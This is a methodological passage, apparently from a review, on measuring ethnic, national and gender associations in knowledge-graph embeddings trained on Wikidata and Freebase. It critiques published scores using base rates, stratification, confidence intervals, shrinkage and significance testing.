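Du and colleagues' other measure applies to individuals. It estimates how much harder it would be to predict an engineer's occupation if the graph had recorded that person as a woman instead of a man, with every other triple unchanged. Computing this exactly would require retraining the model for each person, so they use influence functions. These approximate the effect of a training example from how quickly the loss on that example changes as the vectors move, and how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises.

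For TransE with a squared distance, the estimate simplifies to

flip effect ≈ constant × (A − B) · (o − s − p) ÷ c

where c grows with the number of triples that include the person. Apart from c, this is the main term of the nudge score for the same model. Someone with hundreds of recorded facts barely moves when one of them changes, whereas the nudge moves everyone by the same distance. Among journalists, Du and colleagues found that the two measures mostly agreed, but many people with a clear nudge score had a flip effect close to zero.

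The researchers checked the influence functions by deleting between 500 and 5,000 triples, retraining the model, and comparing the predicted and actual changes in the error gap. The correlation was above 0.95 for every occupation, which supports the method for the error gap but does not directly test it for individual flips. The average flip effect within each occupation correlated only weakly with the error gap, at about 0.27. The correlation rose to about 0.50 when they averaged men and women separately and added the two results, so that a large majority of one gender could not dominate.

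Du and colleagues describe the flip effect as causal. It is causal in the narrow sense that it estimates how an edit to the graph would change the model's prediction. It does not estimate how a person's gender affects their career. They studied only gender, so their results don't show how the error gap and the flip effect behave for nationality or ethnicity.

### Why none of these measures controls for real differences

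If a graph correctly recorded every worker in a country where economists were three times as common in group A as in group B, a model that learned the graph well should make "economist" fit group A better than group B. The nudge score, the projection and the flip effect would then all show an association. The flip effect would show one even though it holds a person's other facts constant, because it uses the occupation's vector, which already reflects who the economists are. The error gap could be positive or negative, depending on the sizes of the groups.

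All four formulas use only vectors learned from the graph alone. None includes a term for each group's real share of the occupation. Calculating what remains after subtracting that share requires outside figures, or at least a comparison with the counts in the graph.

### What Fisher and colleagues found

Fisher and colleagues applied the nudge to TransE vectors from Wikidata, leaving out occupations with fewer than 20 recorded people. The table lists the ten highest scores in each direction for one pair of ethnic groups and one pair of nationalities.

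| Rank | Jewish over African American | African American over Jewish | United Kingdom over United States | United States over United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opinion journalist 0.217 | Canadian football player 0.217 | Civil servant 0.100 | Professional wrestler 0.132 |
| 2 | Rabbi 0.206 | American football player 0.180 | Stand-up comedian 0.095 | Amateur wrestler 0.122 |
| 3 | Theater director 0.190 | Head coach 0.175 | Comedian 0.084 | Canadian football player 0.106 |
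| 4 | Sociologist 0.130 | Baseball player 0.161 | Life peer 0.081 | Sportswriter 0.105 |
| 5 | Literary critic 0.123 | Mixed martial artist 0.137 | Barrister 0.080 | Pornographic actor 0.103 |
| 6 | Publisher 0.122 | Visual artist 0.132 | Bowls player 0.077 | Dancer 0.102 |
| 7 | Translator 0.112 | Dancer 0.122 | Colonial administrator 0.066 | Baseball manager 0.097 |
| 8 | Entrepreneur 0.108 | Civil rights advocate 0.121 | Rugby union player 0.063 | Manager 0.097 |
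| 9 | Economist 0.104 | Motivational speaker 0.114 | Diplomat 0.063 | Real estate developer 0.097 |
| 10 | Restaurateur 0.089 | Basketball coach 0.107 | Television presenter 0.063 | Aikidoka 0.095 |

The ethnic lists follow familiar stereotypes, with writing, scholarship and business on one side and sport and performance on the other. The nationality lists are more mixed.

The scores have no natural unit. Fisher and colleagues trained their model with a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so a score of 0.104 for economist means that the nudge multiplies its odds by about 1.11 relative to an occupation whose score stays the same. A step twice as long would make the factor 1.23, and neither number estimates how much more common economists are in one group than in another.

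The scores grow with the distance between the two group vectors, and this distance differs from pair to pair. So it would also be a mistake to conclude from the larger scores in the ethnic lists that the model links jobs to ethnicity more strongly than to nationality.

Fisher and colleagues repeated the comparisons with TransE on a Freebase sample. The occupations with the highest scores for Jewish over African American were rabbi (0.098), banker (0.081) and economist (0.066). Those with the highest scores for African American over Jewish were basketball player (0.096), minister (0.073) and pastor (0.055). In the country lists, the top occupations were barrister (0.074) and solicitor (0.058) for the United Kingdom, and basketball coach (0.050) and talk show host (0.045) for the United States.

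The Wikidata and Freebase results share few associations. Of the 20 highest-scoring occupations in each list, five appear in both graphs for Jewish, four for African American, four for the United Kingdom and none for the United States. This is partly because the two graphs divide work into different occupations, but an occupation that appears in only one graph is still weak evidence of a general association. Economist has better support because it appears in both.

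Two other studies of Freebase linked some scholarly occupations with England or the United Kingdom more than with the United States, a pattern that is less clear in these lists. With TransE, Keidar and colleagues' highest scores for England over the United States were for mathematician (0.0160) and biologist (0.0158), while television director (0.0250) and television producer (0.0227) leaned most towards the United States. Bourli's projections linked the United Kingdom with philosopher, botanist and mathematician, and the United States with American football player, attorney and baseball player. The studies used different measures and different samples of Freebase, but any gaps in its coverage could have affected both.

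### One pair of groups at a time

Each of these lists compares two groups. Fisher and colleagues chose this design for clarity, although they recognised that a graph contains hundreds of nationalities and that a person may have none, one or several. Two hundred nationalities would form 19,900 pairs, each with its own ranking.

Calculating them all is easier than it sounds. When the score is linear, the scores for different pairs add up:

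A over C = (A over B) + (B over C)

Two hundred numbers per occupation, one for each nationality, are therefore enough to produce all 19,900 pairwise comparisons. Interpreting the comparisons is harder, because the result depends on which two nationalities are compared. If economist scored 0.05 for the United Kingdom over the United States and −0.08 for the United States over India, it would score −0.03 for the United Kingdom over India. Economist would then appear as a British occupation in a published list that compares the United Kingdom with the United States, but not in one that compares it with India, even though both lists come from the same model.

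Fisher and colleagues suggest comparing one nationality with the average of all the others, but they warn that the result depends heavily on which nationalities are included and how they are weighted. If all are weighted equally, a country with a handful of recorded people and a noisy vector counts as much as the United States. Weighting by the number of recorded people makes the average mostly represent the few countries with the best coverage.

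Keidar and colleagues instead calculate a score for each nationality and average these scores into one number for nationality as a whole. That number helps in deciding whether nationality or gender needs more attention, but it doesn't show which country is linked to which job.

### Why nationality cannot be changed on its own

Most people with British citizenship were born in Britain and speak English, and many of their schools and employers are British. A model learns from all these facts together. If barristers score highly for the United Kingdom, it could be because of their citizenship, birthplace, universities or any combination of these.

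The nudge does not separate citizenship from related attributes such as birthplace, because it changes the person's vector, which the model uses for every relation. A step towards British citizenship also raises the person's score for being born in London if London's vector points in a similar direction. The change in the score for barrister therefore reflects all the ways in which the person has become more British.

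Keidar and colleagues' results show how much citizenship, birthplace and language overlap. They trained a classifier to predict occupations from Wikidata vectors, then added up how far the predicted share of each occupation differed between people with and without a given attribute. A total of 0 means no difference, and the maximum is 2. With TransE vectors, the average was 0.53 for citizenship, 0.52 for place of birth and 0.46 for languages spoken. With ComplEx, the averages were 0.55, 0.51 and 0.57. Birthplace and language were about as informative as citizenship, and the figures do not show which one mattered.

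A flip has the opposite problem, because it leaves birthplace and language as they were. In a simplified example, a typical Briton is at 1 on a line, a typical American is at 0, and citizenship, birthplace and language each contribute a third of a person's position. Changing only the Briton's citizenship moves them to 2/3, only a third of the way to the typical American. The result describes an American citizen who was born in Britain and has a Briton's language record. That combination is uncommon and may tell us little about most Americans. Gender raises a similar difficulty, since given names usually go with it, but nationality is tied to many more facts in a person's record.

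Changing all three facts together would cover the whole distance, but researchers would then have to decide what else belongs with nationality. A British university or a position in a British rugby team might count. A person's job can almost be inferred from their position in a team, and in Keidar and colleagues' results for TransE, team position scored 1.21, more than twice the score for citizenship.

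## Base rates: group size and occupation size

An association score is easier to judge alongside the counts in the graph used to train the model. These counts show how many people of each group hold each occupation, so researchers can check, without outside figures, whether a score agrees in direction with the data. Researchers need to account for the sizes of the groups and of the occupation, because both affect a raw count.

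### Equal rates and equal numbers

Bourli offers two definitions of an occupation that leans towards neither group. Under the equal-rate definition, the same share of each group holds the job. Under the equal-number definition, the job has as many holders from one group as from the other. For an occupation o and groups A and B:

equal rates: P(o | A) = P(o | B)

equal numbers: P(A | o) = P(B | o)

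Here P(o | A) is the probability that a member of group A holds the job, and P(A | o) is the probability that someone who holds the job belongs to group A. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(A | o) = P(o | A) × P(A) ÷ P(o)

Dividing this equation by the same one for group B removes P(o) and leaves

A's holders ÷ B's holders = rate ratio × (size of A ÷ size of B)

If the groups are the same size, the last factor is 1 and the two definitions agree. If the sizes differ, no occupation that anyone holds can satisfy both definitions.

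In Bourli's example, a dataset contains 1,000 men and 100 women, and 90 of the men and 80 of the women hold a certain job. The job is strongly female under the equal-rate definition, because 9% of the men and 80% of the women hold it. The equal-number definition makes it slightly male, because ten more men than women hold it. The ratio of the men's rate to the women's is 0.1125, and multiplying it by the tenfold difference in group size gives 1.125, the ratio of male to female holders (90 ÷ 80).

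The same reversal occurs in real data. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, re-examined a measure that counted an object as male if more than half of the people pictured with it were men. Their photographs showed about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men made up 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the measure counted ovens as male. But dividing the ratio of men to women pictured with ovens (56 ÷ 44, or about 1.3) by 2.5 gives a rate ratio of about 0.5, so a photograph of a man was about half as likely to include an oven as a photograph of a woman. A model trained on these pictures linked ovens to women even more strongly, and the measure wrongly recorded this as a reduction in bias.

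Labour economists avoid the problem by comparing an occupation with the whole workforce. Kujundzic and Pieters (2025), in *Consistent Segregation Metrics*, define a female occupation as one in which women's share is higher than their share of all workers, which is equivalent to the equal-rate definition. Fisher and colleagues' copy of Wikidata contains 1,588 Jewish and 16,280 African American people. By the same rule, an occupation is neutral between these two groups when 8.9% of its members from them are Jewish, rather than 50%.

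The equal-number definition is still useful when, for example, a search service lists publishers, because the within-occupation share determines whom users see. Bourli's equal-number difference is the number of A's holders minus the number of B's holders, divided by their total. This equals 2q − 1, which is also the value of Du and colleagues' error gap (previous section) in the simplified case. But equal rates are the better standard for judging whether a job is linked to a group. About 83% of the people in Bourli's Wikidata sample are men, so most occupations would count as male by the equal-number standard for that reason alone.

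Bourli calls the equal-rate definition "equal opportunity", but in research on fair machine learning, including *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, that term usually means that a model correctly identifies the same share of the people who actually hold a job in each group. The usual name for equal rates is "demographic parity".

### Differences, ratios and odds

Researchers can compare two rates by subtracting them, dividing them or comparing the odds. The odds are the number of people who hold the job divided by the number who do not. Taking the natural logarithm of a ratio makes the scale symmetrical around 0, so a ratio of 3 becomes 1.10, a ratio of one third becomes −1.10, and a ratio of 1 becomes 0.

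The choice affects which occupations rank highest. The table compares a common job and a rare one in two invented groups of 10,000 people each.

| | Common job | Rare job |
|---|---|---|
| Holders in group A | 3,000 (30%) | 30 (0.3%) |
| Holders in group B | 2,500 (25%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Rate difference | 5 points | 0.2 points |
| Rate ratio | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Log rate ratio | 0.18 | 1.10 |
| Odds ratio | 1.29 | 3.01 |
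| Log odds ratio | 0.25 | 1.10 |

The difference ranks the common job first, and the other measures rank the rare job first. Bourli chose the difference, partly because tests on artificial graphs suggested that popular occupations have more biased vectors. Her worked example of the contrast contains an arithmetic error. In it, 200 of 1,000 men and 10 of 100 women hold one job, while 800 of the men and 10 of the women hold another. The differences are 0.1 and 0.7, and the ratios are 2 and 8. Bourli rescales ratios above 1 to 1 − 1 ÷ ratio, which gives 0.5 and 0.875, but the thesis prints 0.125 for the second job. With the correct figure, both measures rank the second job higher, so the example does not show the contrast.

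In *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) ranked the labels in a large image collection by how differently they applied to men and women. The 100 labels with the largest rate differences each appeared on at least 6,104 images. The 100 with the largest log rate ratios each appeared on at most 10,551, and some on only 15. Ranking by difference linked women with "Beauty" and "Happiness", while ranking by ratio linked them with "Treggings" and "Boho-chic". Rare labels can rank high by ratio partly because a ratio can become very large when one of its counts is tiny.

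Aka and colleagues preferred a compromise called normalised pointwise mutual information. One version divides the log rate ratio by the absolute value of the logarithm of the label's overall frequency, which shrinks the results for rare labels. In the invented example, it gives 0.14 for the common job and 0.18 for the rare one. In the image collection, its top 100 labels included some as rare as 35 images and some as common as 562,445.

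The difference has the opposite weakness, because a rare occupation always looks nearly neutral. When Das and colleagues applied Bourli's rate difference to gender in 13 countries and regions, "epidemiologist" and "hydrologist" were among the neutral occupations in almost all of them. Fisher and colleagues counted 409 male and 174 female epidemiologists in Wikidata. Since men outnumber women in Wikidata by about five to one, the job is roughly twice as common among women as among men. The difference in rates is still tiny because few people of either sex are epidemiologists.

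The overall rate of any outcome mathematically limits how much two groups can differ on it. In *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) worked out the limits for two groups of equal size. If 90% of children are vaccinated, the rate ratio between the groups cannot exceed 1.25 and the difference cannot exceed 20 percentage points. By the same reasoning, if 0.2% of people hold a job, the groups' rates cannot differ by more than 0.4 percentage points, even if every holder belongs to one group.

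The rate ratio also changes if researchers count the people without the outcome instead of those with it. In Brazil, Houweling and colleagues found that rich women were 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have a skilled attendant at childbirth, but poor women were more than 20 times as likely as rich women to have none. The odds ratio avoids this problem because the same switch only replaces it with its reciprocal.

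More importantly, Charles and Grusky (1995) argue in *Models for Describing the Underlying Structure of Sex Segregation* that only measures built from odds ratios are unaffected by both group size and occupation size. Kujundzic and Pieters illustrate this with a labour market of two occupations, where 60 of 70 women and 30 of 100 men work in the second. They then triple the number of women, double the number of men, halve the size of the first occupation and double the size of the second. The difference in rates falls from 56 to 33 points and the rate ratio from 2.9 to 1.5, but the odds ratio of women to men stays at 14.

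Editors of a knowledge graph may import a long list of people in one occupation, such as footballers. This lowers the rate of every other occupation, most of all in the group with the most footballers. Comparing two specific occupations avoids this problem. Charles and Grusky extend this idea by taking the logarithm of the ratio of women to men in each occupation and subtracting the average of these logarithms across all occupations. The method fails when a count is zero, as it often is in Wikidata.

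For most jobs in a large graph, the odds ratio and the rate ratio are almost the same, because few people hold any one job. Group size then matters mainly for the zero point. Taking logarithms of the earlier equation gives

log of count ratio = log rate ratio + log of (size of A ÷ size of B)

The last term is the same for every occupation, so ranking occupations by the ratio of their counts gives the same order as ranking them by rate ratio. However, using the count ratio can associate an occupation with the wrong group.

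### Publishers, guitarists and scientists

Fisher and colleagues encountered this problem in their Wikidata results. Their measure associated "publisher" more with Jewish people than with African Americans, although the data contained 18 African American publishers and 16 Jewish ones. They called this an extreme case, said the cause was hard to diagnose, and took it as evidence that their measure finds biases that simple counts miss. However, the group totals, given in a footnote to the same passage, are enough to explain the direction of the score.

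| Occupation | Direction of score | Holders | Rates | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Jewish | 16 Jewish, 18 African American | 1.01%, 0.11% | 9.1 |
| Guitarist | United Kingdom | 1,646 UK, 4,049 US | 1.26%, 1.04% | 1.2 |
| Scientist | United Kingdom | 169 UK, 881 US | 0.13%, 0.23% | 0.57 |

Publishers are about nine times as common among the people labelled Jewish, but the counts are so small that the exact ratio is very uncertain. The comparison of guitarists uses group totals of about 390,000 people for the United States and 131,000 for the United Kingdom. The graph contains more American guitarists, but a slightly larger share of the British people in it play the guitar. Das and colleagues' later totals, 426,281 and 156,601, would reduce the ratio of the British share to the American share to 1.1, so the British share would still be larger.

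"Scientist" does not fit this explanation. The American rate is about 1.75 times the British rate, yet the score leaned British. Moving the zero point would not explain this, because it would shift all occupations equally and "scientist" would still be the seventeenth most British-leaning. One possible reason is that the vector for "scientist" depends on scientists from every country, whose other recorded facts may resemble those of British people more than those of Americans. The counts are not enough to test this.

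The guitarist and scientist figures assume that the column headings in the published UK table are swapped, as its entries for life peers and rugby players suggested earlier. Two of the Freebase tables appear to have the same error. The first lists 20 female and 185 male nurses, but another table for the same dataset reverses those counts. The second lists 32 African American rabbis and no Jewish ones. If the UK headings were correct, "scientist" would easily fit the British lean, but barristers would be far more common among Americans.

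The group totals also let us check the rest of Fisher and colleagues' published Wikidata lists for these two pairs, which contain 20 occupations in each direction. The results below use corrected UK headings.

| List | Raw counts agree with score | Rates agree with score |
|---|---|---|
| Jewish over African American | 6 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| African American over Jewish | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| United Kingdom over United States | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
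| United States over United Kingdom | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Publisher is far from an extreme case. Fourteen of the 20 occupations that lean Jewish have more African American holders, simply because the graph has ten times as many people with that label. The direction of the score matches the rates for 74 of the 80 occupations, but matches the raw counts for only 58. The six exceptions for rates are scientist, restaurateur, academic, pornographic actor, agronomist and urban planner. Most of these involve very few people; for example, the graph has only one Jewish restaurateur.

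So the directions of these scores mostly follow differences in the training data, but their sizes follow the data less closely. "Translator" has the highest rate ratio in the Jewish list, 238, but its score of 0.112 is lower than the 0.190 for "theater director", which has a ratio of 2.9.

### What rates show in Freebase

Bourli calculated the rate difference in a Freebase sample before looking at any vectors. The sample had 10,213 people from the United States and 1,621 from the United Kingdom, and 602 African American and 166 German people. The table gives the five occupations with the largest difference in each direction, in percentage points.

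| United States over United Kingdom | United Kingdom over United States | African American over German | German over African American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer 9.0 | Engineer 4.8 | Musician 27.0 | Scientist 13.5 |
| Actor 5.9 | Writer 3.8 | Singer 16.7 | Philosopher 12.5 |
| Businessperson 3.9 | Mathematician 3.4 | Actor 13.6 | Mathematician 8.9 |
| Singer 3.9 | Physician 2.8 | Songwriter 7.5 | Banker 7.8 |
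| Baseball player 2.7 | Novelist 2.8 | Jazz pianist 3.7 | Physicist 7.1 |

The facts themselves contain these gaps, so a model could learn them without adding any skew. The lists also reflect Bourli's choice of measure, because taking a difference favours common occupations such as lawyer and actor. Some of the gaps involve few people. For example, 13 German bankers and no African American ones would produce the figure for bankers.

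Bourli treated an occupation as neutral if its difference was within 0.1 points of zero for nationality or 1 point for ethnicity. She chose these limits by looking for a jump in the number of neutral occupations. Only 2 of 60 occupations were neutral for nationality and 6 of 46 for ethnicity. The nationality limit is so narrow that two British holders and no American ones would be enough to label an occupation British, so the size of the difference is more informative than the label.

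### Comparing people of the same period and gender

Bourli's German list brings to mind the philosophers and scientists of earlier centuries, while the African American list includes songwriters and jazz pianists. If the two groups were born in different periods, some of the difference between the lists could come from the kinds of people a graph records from each period. Gender can have a similar effect, because a group whose recorded members are mostly men will include more people in mostly male jobs.

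Stratification deals with this by dividing people into strata, such as men born before 1900, and comparing the groups within each stratum. In the invented example below, each group has 1,000 people.

| Stratum | Philosophers in group A | Philosophers in group B | Rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men born before 1900 | 28 of 700 | 4 of 100 | 4% |
| Women born before 1900 | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 1% |
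| Men born since 1900 | 2 of 100 | 8 of 400 | 2% |
| Women born since 1900 | 1 of 100 | 4 of 400 | 1% |
| Everyone | 32 of 1,000 | 17 of 1,000 | 3.2% in A, 1.7% in B |

Overall, philosophers are nearly twice as common in group A as in group B. Within each stratum the rates are identical, so the whole difference comes from group A having more men born before 1900. Dividing people by birth period alone would still have left rates of 3.6% in group A and 2.5% in group B among those born before 1900, because group A's older members are mostly men.

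To get a single figure, researchers can apply each group's rates to the same mix of people:

standardised rate = sum over strata of (stratum's share of the mix × group's rate in that stratum)

If each stratum makes up a quarter of the mix, both groups have a standardised rate of 2%. A single figure can hide differences between strata. In the earlier example of a country that once barred group B from practising law, the rate ratio was 20 among older workers and 1 among younger ones, so an average of the two would not describe either generation.

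Wikidata has the information needed for such comparisons, at least for some people. *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* divided citizens of 21 countries and regions by gender and by age (19 to 45 and 60 to 90). Every country and region had unequal numbers of men and women, and of young and old people. Das and colleagues measured gender differences separately in each place, in effect stratifying by country. They found that "activist" leaned female in the Middle East but was neutral in Western countries, a contrast that a single worldwide figure would have hidden. Both studies examined the effects of gender or age, and neither used these divisions to compare the occupations of two nationalities.

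Stratification can adjust only for facts that the graph records, and it quickly leaves too few people in each stratum. Dividing Wikidata's 16 Jewish publishers among four strata would leave an average of four in each. A poor choice of strata can also hide real differences. If one group has fewer lawyers because fewer of its members could attend law school, comparing only law graduates would remove much of that difference.

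Even a carefully stratified comparison describes the graph rather than society, because its denominator includes only people whom editors recorded and labelled. In Wikidata, one in every 100 people labelled Jewish is a publisher, but this is not the share of all Jewish people who work as publishers. The ninefold ratio may also be partly due to which people were included in the graph.

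## Small counts and count thresholds

The ninefold rate ratio for publishers is based on 34 people, and some other entries in Fisher and colleagues' lists are based on fewer. With counts this small, adding or removing one person can change the result. Researchers therefore usually set a count threshold and leave out any occupation or group with fewer recorded people than the threshold.

### Comparing one couple at a time

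The smallest comparison uses one person from each group. Before developing the nudge, Fisher and colleagues subtracted Michelle Obama's score for each occupation in Wikidata from Barack Obama's. They treated the largest differences in each direction as the most "male" and "female" occupations, then repeated the test with Donald and Melania Trump. The two "male" lists of 20 occupations shared only zoologist, entomologist and ornithologist, and the two "female" lists shared only editor. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from 2,000 occupations would share 0.2 entries on average, so the overlap is probably more than luck, but it is far too small for both comparisons to be measuring gender.

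Some entries were also wrong. The Obamas' "female" list included military commander, although the graph had 1,077 male commanders and no female ones. The Trumps' list included auxiliary bishop, although the graph had 57 male auxiliary bishops and no female ones.

The algebra of dot-product TransE explains why. If s₁ and s₂ are the two people's vectors, p is the relation "occupation" and o is the occupation, the difference in scores is

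(s₁ + p) · o − (s₂ + p) · o = (s₁ − s₂) · o

The term s₁ − s₂ contains every difference between the two people. The Trumps' "female" list included slovenist, a scholar of Slovene language and literature, which probably reflects Melania Trump's birth in Slovenia more than her gender. The nudge replaces s₁ − s₂ with the difference between two group vectors, which training has fitted to many people. But if a group has few recorded members, there is still little data for fitting its vector.

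### What each cut-off counts

Four studies use very different minimums, and they count different things.

| Study | Minimum | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | 20 | Recorded holders of an occupation |
| Keidar and colleagues | 10 | Appearances of a value, such as a country, in the test set |
| Bourli (Wikidata) | More than 500 | Holders of an occupation whose gender is recorded |
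| *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* | 2 men and 2 women | Holders of an occupation in one country or region |

Fisher and colleagues require "at least 20 observations in the knowledge graph", which could mean 20 people with the job overall or 20 across only the two groups being compared. The second reading fits their tables better, because the two groups' combined count in the ethnicity and religion lists never falls below 20 and is exactly 20 for several entries, such as cardinal in Freebase.

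Bourli's minimum is the strictest, partly because she wanted a graph small enough to train on. It left 500 occupations, and she used them only to study gender. Her results for nationality and ethnicity come from a Freebase sample without this filter.

Keidar and colleagues' minimum applies to each value of a relation. They also kept only the five or ten most common professions and merged the others into one class. Ten people are too few to give a reliable total of the differences in their classifier's predictions. If the classifier ignored citizenship and predicted 11 classes equally often, the total for a country with ten people in the test set would still average about 0.77, because ten people cannot spread evenly over 11 classes. For a country with 1,000 people, it would average about 0.08. The effect would be smaller with the real classes, which were not equally common. But the published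 average of 0.53 for citizenship gives small and large countries equal weight, so part of it may be noise.

The weakest threshold is a minimum of two men and two women per occupation. The study that uses it, which covers only gender and age, withholds half of each occupation's holders from training and tests its classifier on a fifth of that half. An occupation with ten women therefore has one woman in the test set on average, and if there is only one, the success rate for women can only be 0% or 100%.

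### Restaurateurs and publishers

A minimum number of people per occupation does not guarantee enough people from each group. "Restaurateur" passed Fisher and colleagues' cut-off with 22 people, but only one of them was Jewish. This will happen often, because people labelled Jewish make up only 8.9% of the two groups combined. If an occupation with 20 holders were equally common in both groups, it would have 1.8 Jewish holders on average.

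A confidence interval shows how uncertain a rate ratio is. Let a and b be the numbers of holders in groups A and B, and n(A) and n(B) the sizes of the groups. The usual 95% interval starts from the logarithm of the ratio:

log rate ratio ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n(A) + 1/b − 1/n(B))

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far the log ratio would typically vary by chance. For restaurateurs, the calculation has three steps:

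1. The rate ratio is (1 ÷ 1,588) ÷ (21 ÷ 16,280) = 0.49, and its natural logarithm is −0.72.
2. The standard error is √(1/1 − 1/1,588 + 1/21 − 1/16,280) = 1.02, so the log ratio lies between −2.72 and 1.29.
3. Converting back from logarithms gives an interval from 0.07 to 3.6.

Restaurateurs could therefore be much rarer among the Jewish people in the graph than among the African American people, or more than three times as common. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only one Jewish restaurateur. With 2,100 African American restaurateurs instead of 21, the standard error would fall only from 1.02 to 1.00.

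For publishers, the log ratio is 2.21 and the standard error is √(1/16 − 1/1,588 + 1/18 − 1/16,280) = 0.34. The interval for the ratio runs from 4.7 to 18, so its exact size is uncertain, but it is clearly above 1.

Of the six occupations whose scores pointed the opposite way from the rates, all except scientist have an interval that includes 1, so chance could explain the mismatch. For scientist, the ratio of the British to the American rate has an interval from 0.48 to 0.67, so small counts do not explain why that score leaned British.

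The formula fails when a count is zero. A simple substitute is the "rule of three", which says that if none of n people has a given job, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. None of the 1,588 Jewish people in the graph is a baseball player, which suggests a rate below 0.19%. The rate for African Americans is 6.0%, which would be at least 32 times as high.

All these calculations treat the recorded people as independent draws from a larger population. But Wikidata's editors often add people in batches, such as everyone in one reference work, so the true uncertainty is larger. An interval also doesn't account for editors covering one group better than the other.

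### What thresholds leave out

A group's near-absence from an occupation can be the strongest evidence of a difference, and requiring 20 people from each group would remove that evidence. Applied to Fisher and colleagues' two Wikidata lists for ethnicity, this rule would keep only 5 of the 40 occupations: entrepreneur, engineer, stage actor, historian and television actor. It would discard restaurateur, but also American football player, which has 1,661 African American holders and one Jewish holder.

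Thresholds also exclude small groups almost entirely. If one person in 1,000 holds a job, a group needs about 20,000 recorded members to have an expected 20 holders. Those 20,000 people would be more than a quarter of everyone whose ethnic group Kronk found in Wikidata. Thresholds also affect countries unevenly. Even with a very low minimum, Das and colleagues had far fewer occupations for Kenya than for the United States.

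A model can still make predictions about members of a group that was left out of the analysis. For example, it can predict a missing occupation for someone from a small country, using vectors trained on data about few people. The study will not detect any skew in these predictions. Merging rare professions into one class causes a similar problem, because a model could predict the wrong rare job for people without changing the result.

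### Pulling small counts towards the overall rate

Shrinkage keeps every occupation but reduces the influence of small counts. It adds to each group some imaginary people who hold the job at the overall rate, then recalculates the ratio. This affects the ratio most when a group has few real people.

Across the two groups, 22 of 17,868 people are restaurateurs, a rate of 0.123%. Adding 1,000 imaginary people to each group at that rate adds 1.23 restaurateurs to each. The Jewish rate becomes 2.23 ÷ 2,588, the African American rate becomes 22.23 ÷ 17,280, and the ratio of the first to the second moves from 0.49 to 0.67. The table gives the same calculation for three other occupations.

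| Occupation | Jewish and African American holders | Rate ratio | 95% interval | Ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurateur | 1, 21 | 0.49 | 0.07 to 3.6 | 0.67 |
| Publisher | 16, 18 | 9.1 | 4.7 to 18 | 6.0 |
| Economist | 27, 15 | 18 | 9.8 to 35 | 11 |
| Translator | 116, 5 | 238 | 97 to 581 | 70 |

Burt Monroe, Michael Colaresi and Kevin Quinn published a well-known version of this method in 2008 to find the words that distinguish two political parties. They used odds instead of rates and divided the log odds ratio by its standard error. The resulting score is about −0.6 for restaurateur and 5.5 for publisher, which ranks publisher near the top and restaurateur near the middle.

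The weakness of shrinkage is that someone has to choose the number of imaginary people. With 100 per group, the ratio for restaurateurs would be 0.52, and with 10,000 it would be 0.91. Shrinkage also assumes that a group with little data resembles the average, which can hide a real difference. The ratio for translators falls from 238 to 70 because the imaginary African Americans include 6.8 translators, more than the five real ones.

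### Testing many occupations at once

A list of the 20 highest scores is drawn from hundreds or thousands of occupations. If 1,000 of them had no link to either group, about 50 would still have a 95% interval that excluded 1. These chance results are overrepresented in the list because it includes only the most extreme scores.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of false positives when researchers test many occupations. For each occupation, they calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real link. They sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, compare the one in position k with 0.05 × k ÷ m, and accept every result up to the last one that falls below its limit. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four pass. If the tests are independent,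 at most 5% of the accepted results should be false on average. The stricter Bonferroni correction would compare every p-value with 0.01 and accept only the first.

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, applied this procedure to hundreds of links between groups of first names and words. To get the p-values, they kept the name vectors fixed and randomly rotated all the word vectors together, which broke any alignment between the two. After each of 10,000 rotations, they repeated the whole search for the best-matching words and counted how often it produced a score as high as the original. Repeating the search gave each rotation the same chance of finding an extreme result by luck. Rotation takes little compute because it needs no new training, but without retraining it cannot show whether a vector would change if the graph had recorded a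 few different people.

### Shuffling labels and retraining

Researchers can test the data more directly by keeping each person's occupation, shuffling the ethnic labels at random, and counting again. After shuffling, the 22 restaurateurs would include one Jewish person or none about 41% of the time, so the real count is unremarkable. The 34 publishers would include 16 or more Jewish people less than once in 100 million shuffles. Shuffling only among people of the same gender and birth period would also control for those two factors.

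To test an association score, researchers have to retrain the vectors and recalculate the score after each shuffle of the labels. This takes a lot of computation for a graph the size of Wikidata, but it shows how large a score can get from small counts, the training or the measure itself when the labels carry no information.

Retraining on the original data with several random seeds measures only how much of a score comes from the randomness of training. *The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2020) tested five methods that turn the nodes of a network into vectors, and only one, HOPE, gave nearly the same vectors every time. For knowledge graphs, Méroué and colleagues varied the starting values, the order of the triples and the corrupted triples one at a time. Each caused about as much instability as varying everything together, so fixing just one of them does not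 make the results stable. Letting several trained models vote on predictions helped only a little, and more accurate models were not necessarily more stable.

A reasonable check is to train the model with five or more random seeds and report the average score and its spread. Agreement on direction alone is weak evidence, because five runs would all agree one time in 16 even if the occupation had no link to the group and each run were equally likely to lean either way. Changing the seed also won't expose a problem that every run shares, such as having only one Jewish restaurateur in the training data.

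### When the measure depends on frequency

Larger counts reduce noise, but they can also shift a vector measure in one direction. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, trained word vectors on English Wikipedia after putting all its words in random order, which kept each word's frequency but destroyed its context. The vectors should have shown no gender associations, but with two common training methods, frequent words still had a male association on average. These words probably resembled "he" because it is also frequent, appearing 11.8 million times in the original text, compared with 3.5 million for "she". A log rate ratio calculated from the counts showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it was noisier for rare words.

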